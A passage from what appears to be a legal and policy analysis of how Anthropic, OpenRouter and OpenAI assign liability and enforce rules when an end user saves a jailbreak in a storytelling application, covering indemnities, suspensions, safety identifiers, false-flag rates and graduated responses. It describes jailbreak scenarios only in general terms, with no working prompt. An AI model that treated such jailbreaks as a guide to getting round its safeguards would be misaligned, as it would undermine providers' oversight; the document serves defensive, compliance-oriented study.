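| Total, without the cost of the defence | | $1,740,000 |

Anthropic could recover at most the $240,000, and only if it proved that the developer's breach caused the expense. It also can't recover the $1.5 million twice, because the indemnity is its only remedy under the terms for covered third-party claims.

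The difference is even greater for a small developer. If it had paid Anthropic only $6,000 in the past year, its liability for Anthropic's own losses would be capped at $6,000, but it would still owe $1.5 million under the indemnity. It would probably go bankrupt, and Anthropic would have to pay most of the judgment, so the indemnity is worth most to Anthropic when the developer has money or insurance.

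In return for taking on this risk, the developer chooses the lawyers and directs the defence, although Anthropic may reject a settlement that would require it to admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation. Anthropic must also tell the developer about the claim promptly and cooperate. If its failure to do either seriously damages the defence, the developer no longer has to pay. The indemnity covers only settlements the developer approved, so Anthropic couldn't settle with the businesswoman on its own and then require the developer to pay.

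The developer's best argument probably lies in the exclusions in K.3. The developer owes nothing "to the extent" that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement, so the amount it owes can be partly reduced. If a third of the businesswoman's claim arose from Anthropic's own violation of law, the developer would owe $1 million instead of $1.5 million.

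It is unclear how far "violations of law" extends. The businesswoman can win only if Anthropic is itself legally responsible for something, so the developer could argue that any judgment against Anthropic proves a violation of law. That reading would leave the indemnity with almost nothing to cover, and an arbitrator would probably look for a narrower one. Ordinary carelessness is hard to classify because K.3 doesn't mention negligence. Anthropic could argue that the parties would have mentioned it if they had wanted to excuse developers from paying whenever a filter was badly designed.

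A developer can also lose Anthropic's legal protection because of a user's jailbreak. Anthropic promises to defend developers against claims that Claude's outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, but only if the use complied with the terms. If a user jailbreaks Claude into reproducing a novel and the publisher sues the developer, the developer may have to defend itself.

### One user and the whole application

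One objection to these terms is that they can let Anthropic punish thousands of people for what one person did. If the storytelling application has 50,000 users and Anthropic suspends it over a single jailbreak, the other 49,999 lose their stories without having done anything wrong. The terms don't require Anthropic to ask the developer to remove the offender first. SpaceXSI's terms, by contrast, normally give the developer time to fix the problem first.

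Anthropic can reply that only the developer can see and control its users. The developer can tell, for example, whether a hundred suspicious messages came from one person or from a hundred. Anthropic advises developers to consider requiring accounts, to explain what is permitted, and to warn, slow down or suspend people who repeatedly break the rules. If developers could keep their own access by blaming their users, they would have less reason to take these steps.

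The reply is right that Anthropic may see only one account sending many requests unless the developer chooses to pass on user IDs. It is also right that the developer can permanently remove a saved jailbreak, whereas Anthropic can only keep blocking it.

Making developers answer for their users is harder to justify on grounds of control, because Anthropic controls most of the safeguards. It can also compare jailbreaks across many applications, so it may recognise a new method long before a small developer does. Some of Anthropic's advice also doesn't suit every product. Restricting users to a limited set of prompts, for example, would work for a bank's help desk but would defeat the purpose of an application where people write their own characters.

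It is hard to tell whether Anthropic often suspends whole applications over one user. It has a commercial reason not to, and warnings based on an entire account's activity suggest that it looks for patterns. Its published ban figures don't show how often this happens, because they cover accounts of all types and don't show how many belonged to developers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's data. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks, such as registering from a country it doesn't support.

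The low success rate could mean that appeals are almost useless or that most of the bans were correct. 新智元 presents it as proof of the first. The figures do show that Anthropic makes many mistakes, and that it reverses a larger share of appealed bans than it used to. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that it granted about 1,500 of 36,000 appeals, or 4%, in the second half of 2024. In the first half of 2026, it granted more than 10%.

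A mistaken ban is a nuisance for most individuals, but it can close a developer's business until someone reviews it. Anthropic lets members of a suspended organisation request a review, though according to its help page, replies to appeals are taking longer than normal. Unless the danger is urgent, Anthropic should have to try a narrower measure first, such as asking the developer to remove one character. That would usually stop the harm just as well, and the developer could do it within hours.

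The uncapped indemnity is harder to defend than suspension. Suspension stops a jailbreak that is still in use, and it can end when the developer fixes the problem. The indemnity applies after the harm is done, and a developer that followed all of Anthropic's advice owes the same $1.5 million as one that ignored it. The old "reasonable efforts" standard would be a sensible test. Anthropic could keep the uncapped indemnity for developers that made no serious effort to control their users, and apply the ordinary 12-month limit to those that did.

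## OpenRouter: enforcement through an intermediary

A developer that uses Claude through the intermediary OpenRouter, rather than buying it directly from Anthropic, has to satisfy both companies. Either can cut off the developer's access when a user writes a jailbreak, though OpenRouter usually has to decide without a copy of what the user wrote.

### The rules a developer accepts and passes on

OpenRouter calls each provider's rules the "Model Terms", which for Claude presumably include Anthropic's usage policy. Under section 5.1 of OpenRouter's terms of 31 August 2026, a developer that uses a model agrees to comply with its Model Terms and to "ensure" that its own customers agree to comply as well. Section 5.2 also obliges the developer to require its customers to follow those terms when using the models. Anthropic doesn't expressly ask developers to do this, so a developer can have a duty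 to OpenRouter, but not to Anthropic, to bind its customers to Anthropic's rules.

A link to Anthropic's policy at the bottom of an application's website probably isn't enough, because the developer promised to get users' agreement to the policy and a link only makes them aware of it. It would be safer to name the policy in the application's own terms and have users accept those terms when they sign up.

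The developer also has to find the correct terms. OpenRouter publishes a list of Model Terms but warns that it may contain "incorrect or missing terms" and makes the developer solely responsible for reviewing them.

Providers can change those rules without any notice from OpenRouter, and under section 5.3 a developer accepts the updated terms by continuing to use the model. OpenRouter has to give 30 days' notice of material changes to its own terms, but a developer whose users choose among twenty providers' models has to monitor those providers' terms itself.

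When Anthropic's ban on cruelty toward its models took effect in November, for example, a developer that kept using Claude through OpenRouter accepted the ban, even without knowing about it. The developer's users may not have accepted it. If the application's terms require them to follow the current version of Anthropic's policy, the ban probably applies to them. But if the developer copied the old list of forbidden uses into its terms, the ban binds only the developer, which has broken its promise under section 5.1 by not updating those terms.

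A court might hesitate to enforce section 5.3 against a developer that never saw the update. New York law governs OpenRouter's terms. *Good News for Businesses* (Yankwitt, 2025) reports that the state's highest court upheld updated terms that users had clicked to accept, but section 5.3 doesn't require a click. OpenRouter could answer that the developer agreed in advance to updates made this way, and that a business can be expected to check its suppliers' terms. That answer is less convincing if the developer is a hobbyist or if nobody could have expected the change.

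### Two bans on circumvention

Section 5.7 forbids customers from circumventing measures that keep certain organisations or countries from using a model. This covers using a VPN to reach a model that is closed to the customer's country, but not jailbreaking a model the customer is allowed to use.

Section 7 bans jailbreaking in a rule about "Red Teaming". The phrase usually means attacking a system to test it, but OpenRouter defines it to include jailbreaking, prompt injection and any other adversarial action designed to compromise a model or violate its Model Terms. A user who saves a jailbreak for fun is therefore red teaming under the contract and needs OpenRouter's written approval first. Section 7 also covers failed attempts.

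Developers also may not "assist or permit" anyone to do these things. It is hard to permit something without knowing about it, so the word "permit" helps a developer that didn't know about a jailbreak, but not one that found a saved jailbreak and left it in place.

Large customers sign a different contract, OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), which has no red-teaming clause. Customers instead agree not to violate the providers' terms or OpenRouter's documentation, and not to let anyone else do so. The documentation's *Red Teaming* page bans jailbreaking without approval, so enterprise customers may be bound by much the same rule.

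### Judging a message that OpenRouter didn't keep

Under section 5.5, OpenRouter may suspend, restrict or end access to a model if it reasonably believes that the developer or a customer "has violated, or may violate" the Model Terms. Read literally, "may violate" covers people who haven't yet violated the terms, such as a developer that advertises its application as having no limits. OpenRouter may also cut off access at the provider's request, even without such a belief of its own.

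By default, OpenRouter doesn't store prompts or responses, but developers can turn storage on. It does store metadata, such as the number of tokens in a request, which can't show what a user wrote. OpenRouter may also keep suspected child sexual abuse material, and text sent to services with a "Safety Retention" policy, which allows storage only to prevent abuse.

OpenRouter says that classifiers check some prompts in transit, even for developers that have chosen zero retention. The company may therefore still have a warning about a message after it no longer has the message itself. For example, it could know the next day that classifiers had flagged an account forty times but be unable to read any of the forty messages.

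Forty flags may not be enough for a reasonable belief. Applications resend earlier messages, so one suspicious line can cause a flag each time the user types something new. The flags could come from forty jailbreaks or from a single grim sentence in a crime novelist's long chat. OpenRouter can't easily tell which without the text, so it should treat the flags as a reason to ask the developer rather than as proof.

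The provider may have the text even when OpenRouter doesn't. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. OpenRouter says that since 18 October 2026, Google may keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days when it serves its models through Vertex. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform, with an exception for some organisations. Anthropic explains that checking each message separately would miss attacks that become visible only across many requests.

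The developer often has the best evidence, because a saved jailbreak stays in its database. Section 5.9 lets OpenRouter ask for information that supports the developer's compliance with the Model Terms, and a developer that doesn't answer may lose access. A developer is much more likely to keep access if it can quickly produce the character description and show that it is harmless or has been deleted.

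The developer can also attach a stable identifier for each end user to every request. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* recommends this because otherwise a block that one person triggers can affect everybody using the application.

### Appeals, credits and arbitration

Section 5.5 directs a suspended developer to resolve the matter with the provider. This makes sense if the provider asked for the suspension, but less sense if OpenRouter acted on its own suspicion, because the provider may not know about it and the developer may not have an account with the provider through which to appeal. OpenRouter ought to review the suspensions it initiates itself.

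The requirement of a reasonable belief gives developers little security, because section 9 lets OpenRouter close any account at any time, without a reason or notice. The reason for a closure still matters financially, since customers buy credits in advance, up to $25,000 at a time, and can normally get a refund only within 24 hours.

Suppose a developer buys $25,000 of credits by card and has spent $5,000 when OpenRouter discovers a user's jailbreak:

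| What OpenRouter does | What happens to the remaining $20,000 |
|---|---|
| Closes the account without relying on a violation | OpenRouter refunds it within 30 days |
| Closes the account because the developer violated the terms | OpenRouter keeps it |
| Cuts off access to Claude only | The developer can spend it on other models, but OpenRouter may cancel unused credits after 365 days |

OpenRouter can suspend access on a reasonable belief that a violation occurred, but it can keep the credits only if one actually did. The developer can argue that the violation must be the developer's own. Section 5.5 makes the developer responsible for its customers' violations, but being responsible for a violation isn't the same as committing it. OpenRouter could reply that the developer accepted this risk. The developer could also argue that losing $20,000 over a jailbreak that cost OpenRouter almost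 nothing is a penalty, which New York courts generally won't enforce.

Section 19 requires arbitration of this dispute if the two sides can't settle within 30 days. It rules out class actions, but either side may use small claims court or ask a court for an injunction. OpenRouter reimburses the filing fee for non-frivolous claims of up to $10,000, and the customer can choose to have the case decided on documents alone. A customer who wins receives at least $1,000, so it can be worth bringing a claim over $60 of credits. Enterprise customers go to the New York courts instead.

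### Whether the developer has a contract with the provider

A developer that promises OpenRouter to follow Anthropic's rules doesn't necessarily make a contract with Anthropic as well.

One argument for a direct contract is that Anthropic offers its commercial terms to anyone who uses its services. In the version that AWS publishes, the terms take effect when the customer first agrees to them or accesses the services, whichever is earlier. A developer that knows about such terms and then uses Claude has arguably accepted Anthropic's offer. Section 5.3 supports this because it describes continued use as "acceptance" of the provider's updated terms.

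On the other hand, the developer pays OpenRouter, uses OpenRouter's access key and may never have opened Anthropic's terms. OpenRouter also gives providers the right to enforce parts of its own contract, which would be largely unnecessary if every customer already had a contract with every provider. This suggests that OpenRouter didn't assume such direct contracts existed, but it isn't decisive, since lawyers often protect a client twice.

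Other intermediaries are clearer about whose terms apply. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic sells Claude, and customers agree to Anthropic's terms. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models there, subject to additional terms. According to Databricks' *Applicable model terms*, when a provider hosts its own model, the provider's terms govern its use instead of the customer's agreement with Databricks. There is also little doubt that a provider's terms apply to OpenRouter customers who bring their own access key, because they had to open an account with the provider to get it.

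A direct contract is therefore plausible for a business that clicked to accept OpenRouter's terms and then used Claude, but much less plausible for users of that business's application, who may never have heard of OpenRouter.

### When a provider can enforce someone else's contract

Without a direct contract, a provider has to show that it is a third-party beneficiary. The leading New York case concerns a forensic laboratory that a state agency was building for New York City. Problems with the excavation caused a neighbouring building to sink by as much as eight inches and added $37 million to the project's cost. The agency's contract with the excavation company named the City as an intended beneficiary. Its contract with the architect did not, though it made the architect liable for extra costs that design errors caused the City's agencies.

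DiFiore (2018), in *Dormitory Auth. of the State of N.Y. v Samson Constr. Co*, wrote for New York's highest court that the City of New York couldn't enforce the Dormitory Authority's contract with its architect. An outsider can enforce a contract if nobody else could recover for the breach, or if the wording clearly shows that the parties meant to allow this. The Authority could sue the architect itself, and the wording wasn't clear enough. One judge dissented on this point and would have let a jury decide.

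Courts generally expect express words in construction contracts, because a building project involves many linked contracts and everyone benefits from everyone else's work. The same is true when a model reaches users through several companies, so a court might well expect express words there too.

Section 20 of OpenRouter's terms makes "Model Providers" intended beneficiaries of several sections, including section 5. A provider could therefore sue a developer for breaking the Model Terms or failing to pass them on. OpenRouter doesn't name the providers, but it may not need to. National Law Review reports that in *Katzeff v. Toyota of Dartmouth*, a court let a car dealership use the arbitration clause in another company's website terms, which gave rights to a class of participating businesses.

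OpenRouter doesn't define "provider", so it is sometimes unclear who the provider is. If Google hosts an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) made by another company, both companies could claim to be its provider.

Only OpenRouter can enforce section 7's ban on unapproved jailbreaking, because section 20 doesn't give providers any rights under section 7. If a jailbreak fails, the provider therefore has to rely on its own terms to prohibit attempts, and Anthropic's policy doesn't clearly prohibit them.

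Providers also aren't beneficiaries of the arbitration clause, which covers disputes between the customer and OpenRouter, so a provider could probably go to court. Uber, by contrast, expressly requires third-party beneficiaries to arbitrate, in terms quoted by the New York Supreme Court (2025). A developer that preferred arbitration could cite *Walton v Comfort Systems USA (Syracuse), Inc*, a decision of New York's highest court in which Singas (2026) restated the ordinary rule that a beneficiary's contractual rights are no greater than those of the parties. OpenRouter would have to arbitrate a claim for damages under section 5, so the developer could argue that a provider must do the same.

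How much the provider could recover may also depend on which contract it sues under. OpenRouter's terms limit what OpenRouter owes its customers, but they have no equivalent of Anthropic's ordinary 12-month cap on what customers owe. Anthropic might therefore prefer to sue as a beneficiary of OpenRouter's terms. The developer could object that Anthropic can't rely on the duties in Anthropic's own terms while ignoring those terms' cap.

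OpenRouter's enterprise agreement gives providers no beneficiary rights. But it makes customers responsible for agreeing to the providers' terms before they use the service, so a provider could try to rely on its direct agreement with the customer instead.

### A chain with a missing rule

Suppose Anthropic supplies Claude to OpenRouter, and a storytelling application uses it under OpenRouter's standard terms. The application's own terms ban harassment and illegal content, but the developer forgot to mention safeguards or providers' rules. A user saves a jailbreak in a character description, the jailbreak works, and Anthropic spends $30,000 investigating it.

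Neither Anthropic nor OpenRouter can sue the user for breaking a promise about safeguards, because the user never made one. The developer can delete the character if its terms allow it, but it can't claim damages for breach of a rule it didn't put in them.

Anthropic might ask a court to read the missing rule into the application's terms. The court in *Walton* did something similar for technicians who tested fire alarms on public projects. Some of their employer's contracts lacked a promise to pay the prevailing local wage. Because a New York statute required that promise, the court held that it was part of every such contract and that the workers could enforce it. In the storytelling case, only OpenRouter's contract required the developer to pass on Anthropic's rules, and the user wasn't a party to that contract.

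Anthropic has a better claim against the developer, which broke its promise to make its users agree to the Model Terms. But Anthropic would struggle to show that this breach caused the $30,000 loss, because the developer can argue that someone determined to defeat Claude's safeguards would have ignored another line in the application's terms.

Anthropic could avoid that difficulty by relying on section 5.5, which makes the developer solely responsible for its customers' violations of the Model Terms. A court would probably reject any defense that customers can't violate terms they never accepted, because it would let the developer escape responsibility through its own failure to pass on the rules.

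The result depends on the developer's terms. The table covers only contract claims and assumes that New York law applies and that users validly accepted the application's terms.

| What the application's terms contain | Can the developer sue the user over the jailbreak? | Can Anthropic? | Did the developer pass on the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards or providers' rules | No | No | No |
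| A duty to follow Anthropic's policy | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| The same duty, and a right for Anthropic to enforce it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, Anthropic is in much the same position as New York City was with the architect. It could argue that nobody else can recover the $30,000, since the developer didn't spend it. But the developer can sue the user for its own losses, such as lost subscriptions during a suspension, so Anthropic isn't the only one with a claim.

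A company higher in the chain can prevent this problem by requiring contracts further down to let it enforce them directly. The Commercial Division Blog (2019) describes a New York construction case in which the main contract required subcontractors' warranties to be directly enforceable by the owner. The court held that a subcontractor couldn't rely on the laboratory decision. OpenRouter's flow-down clause requires developers to impose the providers' rules, but it doesn't require them to let providers enforce those rules against users.

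Most developers have little reason to add that right. It would expose their users to lawsuits from a company many of them have never dealt with. Anthropic can also stop an ordinary jailbreak much faster by blocking it or asking OpenRouter to cut off access than by suing. The right would be more useful against someone who sells jailbreaks to thousands of people and opens a new account whenever the old one is closed.

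## OpenAI: finding the user behind an application and responding to suspicion

If a storytelling application with 50,000 users runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI receives all their messages under the developer's account. To tell users apart, OpenAI relies on the safety identifier, a code that the developer attaches to each request to show which user sent it.

### What the developer sends

The identifier is a short string that stays the same for each user. It's optional, but OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends it for any product where individual people interact with a model. For visitors who haven't signed in, the developer can send a session ID instead. This is much weaker, because a visitor who starts a new session usually gets a new ID.

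To protect privacy, OpenAI asks developers to hash the username or email address, which turns it into a string that can't easily be converted back. The same address always gives the same string, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without being told who they are.

An ordinary hash of an email address isn't anonymous. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match, and OpenAI has the addresses of many ChatGPT users. A developer can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation, or by instead sending a random code that only its own database links to the user. Neither method hides what the messages reveal, such as the user's real name in a character's backstory.

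Identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces. If the storytelling application also illustrates its stories, the developer has to send the same identifier with the image requests, or OpenAI can't connect them to the user. Vercel, an intermediary like OpenRouter, also lets developers attach an identifier to each request so that providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can see which user it came from, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

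### What happens after repeated flags

OpenAI's classifiers sort requests by risk. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes what OpenAI may then do to the user and to the developer's organisation.

The mildest measure against a user is a delay. OpenAI normally shows an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, but may hold the answer back while running more checks. If the request fails them, the user gets no answer. A notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

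If OpenAI has high confidence that a user violated its policies, it blocks the user's identifier, and every later request that carries it returns an error. OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so even a mistaken block stays in place. The developer could give the user a new identifier, but this would also let a real violator get past the block. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers from bypassing its protective measures, so a developer that believes the user is innocent should get OpenAI's written consent before doing so.

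If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. A week should be long enough for a developer to find one saved jailbreak, provided someone reads the warning. Developers can also have notices about a particular identifier sent to their support staff. OpenAI's technical reference describes a "safety case", a record that contains an identifier and a notice and that a developer can retrieve automatically. The developer then looks up the identifier in its own database to find the account.

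OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that OpenAI rates as a high or critical cybersecurity risk. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds and the developer hasn't sent user identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the entire organisation. If the developer has sent them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. All 50,000 users of the storytelling application could therefore lose access because of one person if its developer omits this optional field. Even with identifiers, an organisation can lose access as a whole if its users keep violating the policies.

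This system is also narrow. OpenAI currently blocks identifiers over suspicious biological or chemical activity and has the separate procedure for cybersecurity, though it may change its criteria. A user who jailbreaks a character into writing forbidden erotica may trigger neither, and OpenAI would then have to rely on its general powers under the contract.

Those powers include asking the developer to suspend or close the account of an end user who violates the agreement. If the developer doesn't act promptly, OpenAI may suspend or close the account itself. But the agreement distinguishes people with an "End User Account" from people who reach a model through a customer's application, so this clause may not cover the second group. In any case, OpenAI can't delete an account from the storytelling application's database.

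OpenAI may also suspend the developer for violating the agreement. It promises reasonable efforts to tailor a suspension narrowly, but only in connection with a "Security Emergency". So if one user keeps jailbreaking an application, its developer can ask for a narrow suspension but may not be entitled to one.

### Detection, review and appeals

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the company's main detection methods. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. OpenAI also accepts reports from users and outsiders.

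When these systems flag a conversation or account, trained staff assess it in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time because automated systems can miss what a user meant. For example, a line about poisoning someone is easier to judge if the reviewer can see the earlier chapters of the novel it belongs to.

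In its report on 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI described a system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings automatically. Human reviewers typically identified the individual violations that could lead to an account's closure. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, when automatic checks catch a custom GPT, its builder can edit the configuration to remove the problem instead of appealing.

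OpenAI can warn account holders, suspend their accounts temporarily or close them permanently. It considers the severity of the violation and any earlier ones. Its help page lists "attempts to bypass safety filters" as a reason for a warning, so a failed jailbreak can bring one even though the ban in OpenAI's consumer terms doesn't expressly cover attempts.

The account holder can appeal through a link in the notification email, or through a form if the email is missing. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs and an explanation of why they think the decision was wrong. A developer that wants access back before a seven-day cybersecurity restriction ends has to contact support. An end user of the storytelling application usually gets no such email, so their practical option is to persuade the developer to raise the matter with OpenAI.

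An appeal is hard to write without knowing the accusation. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer complains that the reply to an appeal didn't identify the prompt that caused the warning or the rule it broke. The developer was building ordinary business software and didn't know what to avoid next time. More detail would help honest users, but it would also show jailbreakers which wording to change. Naming the rule and the date of the message seems a fair compromise, since it tells users where to look without explaining how the classifier works.

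In November 2026, many ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. In 凤凰网's Chinese news report *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), one subscriber on the $200-a-month plan reported losing an account over a supposed link to another closed account, which the subscriber denied having. OpenAI rejected the subscriber's appeal in about an hour. These are users' own accounts, and people whom OpenAI banned correctly also complain. When 每日经济新闻's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) covered the closures, OpenAI hadn't published how many accounts it had closed or a specific explanation.

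OpenAI's published figures don't show how often it makes mistakes. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, for January to June 2026, but gives no total for banned accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts between February 2024 and October 2025. Its EU reporting for 2025 covers ChatGPT and custom GPTs but doesn't list developers' access to its models among the services. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the data counts warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions is higher than the number of people who lost access.

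Anthropic does publish ban totals, but they don't show how many bans were mistaken. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its bans rose almost eightfold and its reversals about 25-fold, which could mean more mistakes, more careful reviews, or both. Appeals in the later period equalled only about 3.5% of bans, so the reversals are little guide to how many of the users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned. Many people with a second email address probably open a new account instead of appealing.

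Large platforms make many moderation mistakes. The European Commission reports that platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate among all decisions is probably lower.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people if violators are rare. In a hypothetical application with one million users, suppose 1,000 are trying to defeat its safeguards. The detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

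The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 violators and 9,990 (1%) of the other 999,000 users. Fewer than 9% of the 10,940 flagged users are violators, although the detector classifies about 99% of all users correctly. The table shows how this share changes if the detector wrongly flags fewer users.

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Violators flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
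|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.005% | 950 | 50 | 95% |

If the application automatically closed every flagged account and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of innocent users, more than ten innocent people would lose their accounts for each violator banned. At 0.1%, slightly more than half of the bans would still be wrong. For 95% of bans to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 20,000.

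A developer should also check whether an advertised error rate applies to messages or to users. If a filter wrongly flags one message in 1,000 and a user sends 100 messages, the chance of at least one false flag is about 9.5%, assuming the errors are independent. A rule that closes an account after a single flag would therefore ban almost a tenth of the innocent users who send that many messages.

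A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes. Suppose another detector with the same accuracy examines only the 10,940 flagged users. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 903 violators and 100 innocent users remain, and 90% of the remaining flags are correct. But two similar classifiers may both flag the same user for writing a crime novel, in which case the second adds little. A human who reads the whole story is more likely to catch that mistake. At five minutes per user, reviewing all the flagged users would take about 912 hours, or roughly 23 working weeks for one person. That would be a serious expense for a small developer, but not for a company with a million users.

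The developer can also use the detector where violations are more common. Suppose 2,000 users advertise their published characters as having no limits, and half of those users are knowingly trying to bypass safeguards. The same detector would flag 950 violators and only ten innocent users, so 99% of the flags would be right. Starting with saved instructions that other users have reported may also raise the share of correct flags, though some people will report characters they merely dislike.

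Automatic bans are therefore a bad idea unless false flags are extremely rare. Automatically blocking single messages is easier to defend, because 9,990 people lose much less if each loses one reply than if each loses an account. Even for suspected child sexual abuse material, OpenAI's 2024 report describes temporarily removing content that a classifier flags, then having a human moderator decide whether it's illegal.

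### What the application can do

The developer should require stronger evidence for measures that would do more harm if its suspicion is wrong. The order below is approximate. For example, hiding a character that thousands of people use can do more harm than warning its author.

| Measure | Evidence it needs | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the message | One automatic flag | The user loses a reply and has to rephrase |
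| Hide or remove the saved instruction | A flag to hide it for a short time; a person's reading of the text to remove it | The author loses work, and others lose the character |
| Warn the user | Text that plausibly breaks a rule, or several separate flags | An honest writer feels accused and avoids legitimate subjects |
| Slow the user down | Repeated flagged attempts in a short period | A paying customer gets a worse service |
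| Add filtering | A pattern of flags on one account or character | The application refuses more harmless scenes |
| Require identification | Signs of serious or repeated abuse, or of a return after a ban | The user gives up privacy or leaves |
| Suspend the account | A person's review that finds a probable knowing breach, or an urgent danger | The user loses access for days |
| Close the account | A reviewed record of a serious or repeated knowing breach, and normally the user's reply | The user may permanently lose stories and money |
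| Report to the provider | A reviewed example of a bypass, or a reasonable request from the provider | The provider may investigate or block an innocent person |
| Report to the police | A credible threat, evidence of a serious crime, or a legal duty to report | An innocent person may face a police investigation |

Hiding a saved instruction is often the best early response, because the developer can quickly restore the character if the text turns out to be harmless. Deleting it is riskier because that destroys the author's work and possibly the only evidence. The developer should keep a copy with restricted access until the appeal period ends.

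If an outsider later reviews the decision, a developer without that copy of the character description will struggle to show that it was right to suspend the author. The Appeals Centre, a European body that settles disputes between users and platforms out of court, reported that in the vast majority of its account-suspension cases, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needed for an independent review (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

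A warning works best when it quotes the suspicious line and explains what to change. Someone who unknowingly imported a jailbreak will often delete it. Restoring the line after a warning is much better evidence of intent than another flag.

Developers can add filtering with OpenAI's free moderation tool, which checks text for several kinds of harmful content. Like Anthropic, OpenAI also suggests restricting what users can type, but this doesn't suit an application for writing stories. Applying a stricter filter only to the suspected account or character would bother fewer people.

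Asking users for identification is more intrusive. OpenAI recommends generally requiring users to register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. But people use storytelling applications to write about sex, illness and family secrets. If the application leaks its records, users will be harmed much more if their stories are stored with a passport scan than with an invented username. A developer should usually ask for identification only when a user's conduct gives it a specific reason to.

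Suspension can harm a user even when the provider corrects its mistake. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account 11 days later. Someone who uses an application for work could miss a deadline in that time. The developer should let a suspended user download their stories unless the stories themselves are dangerous or illegal. Some users, particularly in the EU, may also have a legal right to be given reasons and to appeal.

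Reporting a jailbreak to the provider is most useful when it defeats a safeguard in the model, because the provider may be able to fix the safeguard for every application. OpenAI asks developers to report safety and security problems through its vulnerability disclosure programme. Often the developer can describe the method without naming the user, which greatly reduces the harm to the user if the developer's suspicion is wrong.

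The developer shouldn't leave a dangerous character online while it waits for OpenAI to reply. In September 2025, researchers from CCDH, a group that campaigns against online harm, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's reporting form. OpenAI didn't respond to 19 of them, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This was a small test of a public form, and a business customer may get a better response.

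Reporting a user to the police requires a different kind of evidence. A jailbreak instruction or a fictional murder will rarely justify a report by itself. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and this is a sensible test for applications too. A named victim, a date and signs that the user has obtained a weapon would be far more worrying than an elaborate attempt to make a fictional character swear. Child sexual abuse material needs separate procedures, because the law may require a report whether or not anyone used a jailbreak. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* advises developers to send users' reports to a monitored queue with enough information for staff to make a decision.

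The developer doesn't have to try every mild measure first. It should suspend the account and call the police immediately if a user asks how to poison a real neighbour tomorrow. If a user saves a line that might just be robot dialogue, the developer only needs to hide the line and ask the user about it.

### Users who come back with new accounts

Closing a user's account does little if they can easily open another, because the new account normally has a new safety identifier that OpenAI hasn't blocked. OpenAI therefore tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If a developer is confident that a new account belongs to a blocked user, it can send the old identifier with that account's requests, and the block will apply again. The developer should also base the identifier on something the user can't easily change, such as an internal account number rather than an email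 address.

OpenAI tries to keep banned users from returning to its own services by banning their other accounts and detecting new ones. 机器之心 reports that in early November 2026, OpenAI also began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card. Such limits make repeated evasion more expensive, but they can also restrict families who share a computer and a card. A shared internet address is even weaker evidence that accounts belong to the same person, because everyone in a school or office may appear to use the same one.

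Linking accounts creates more false accusations. If an application correctly bans 950 violators who each share a device or network with three innocent users, banning every linked account would also ban 2,850 innocent people. A shared device together with the same unusual jailbreak text is much better evidence than either alone.

Account closures also tend to hurt honest users more than determined violators. A novelist may lose three years of drafts, whereas someone who expected a ban may lose only a throwaway email address. Developers should therefore put more effort into removing the jailbreak than into punishing accounts. They can search for copies of a known jailbreak whenever anyone saves a character, though exact matching will miss edited versions. They can also make new users wait a week before publishing characters to everyone. Most honest newcomers would barely notice the delay, but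 repeat violators would face it each time they opened a new account after a ban.

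## Microsoft's suit over bypassed Azure safeguards

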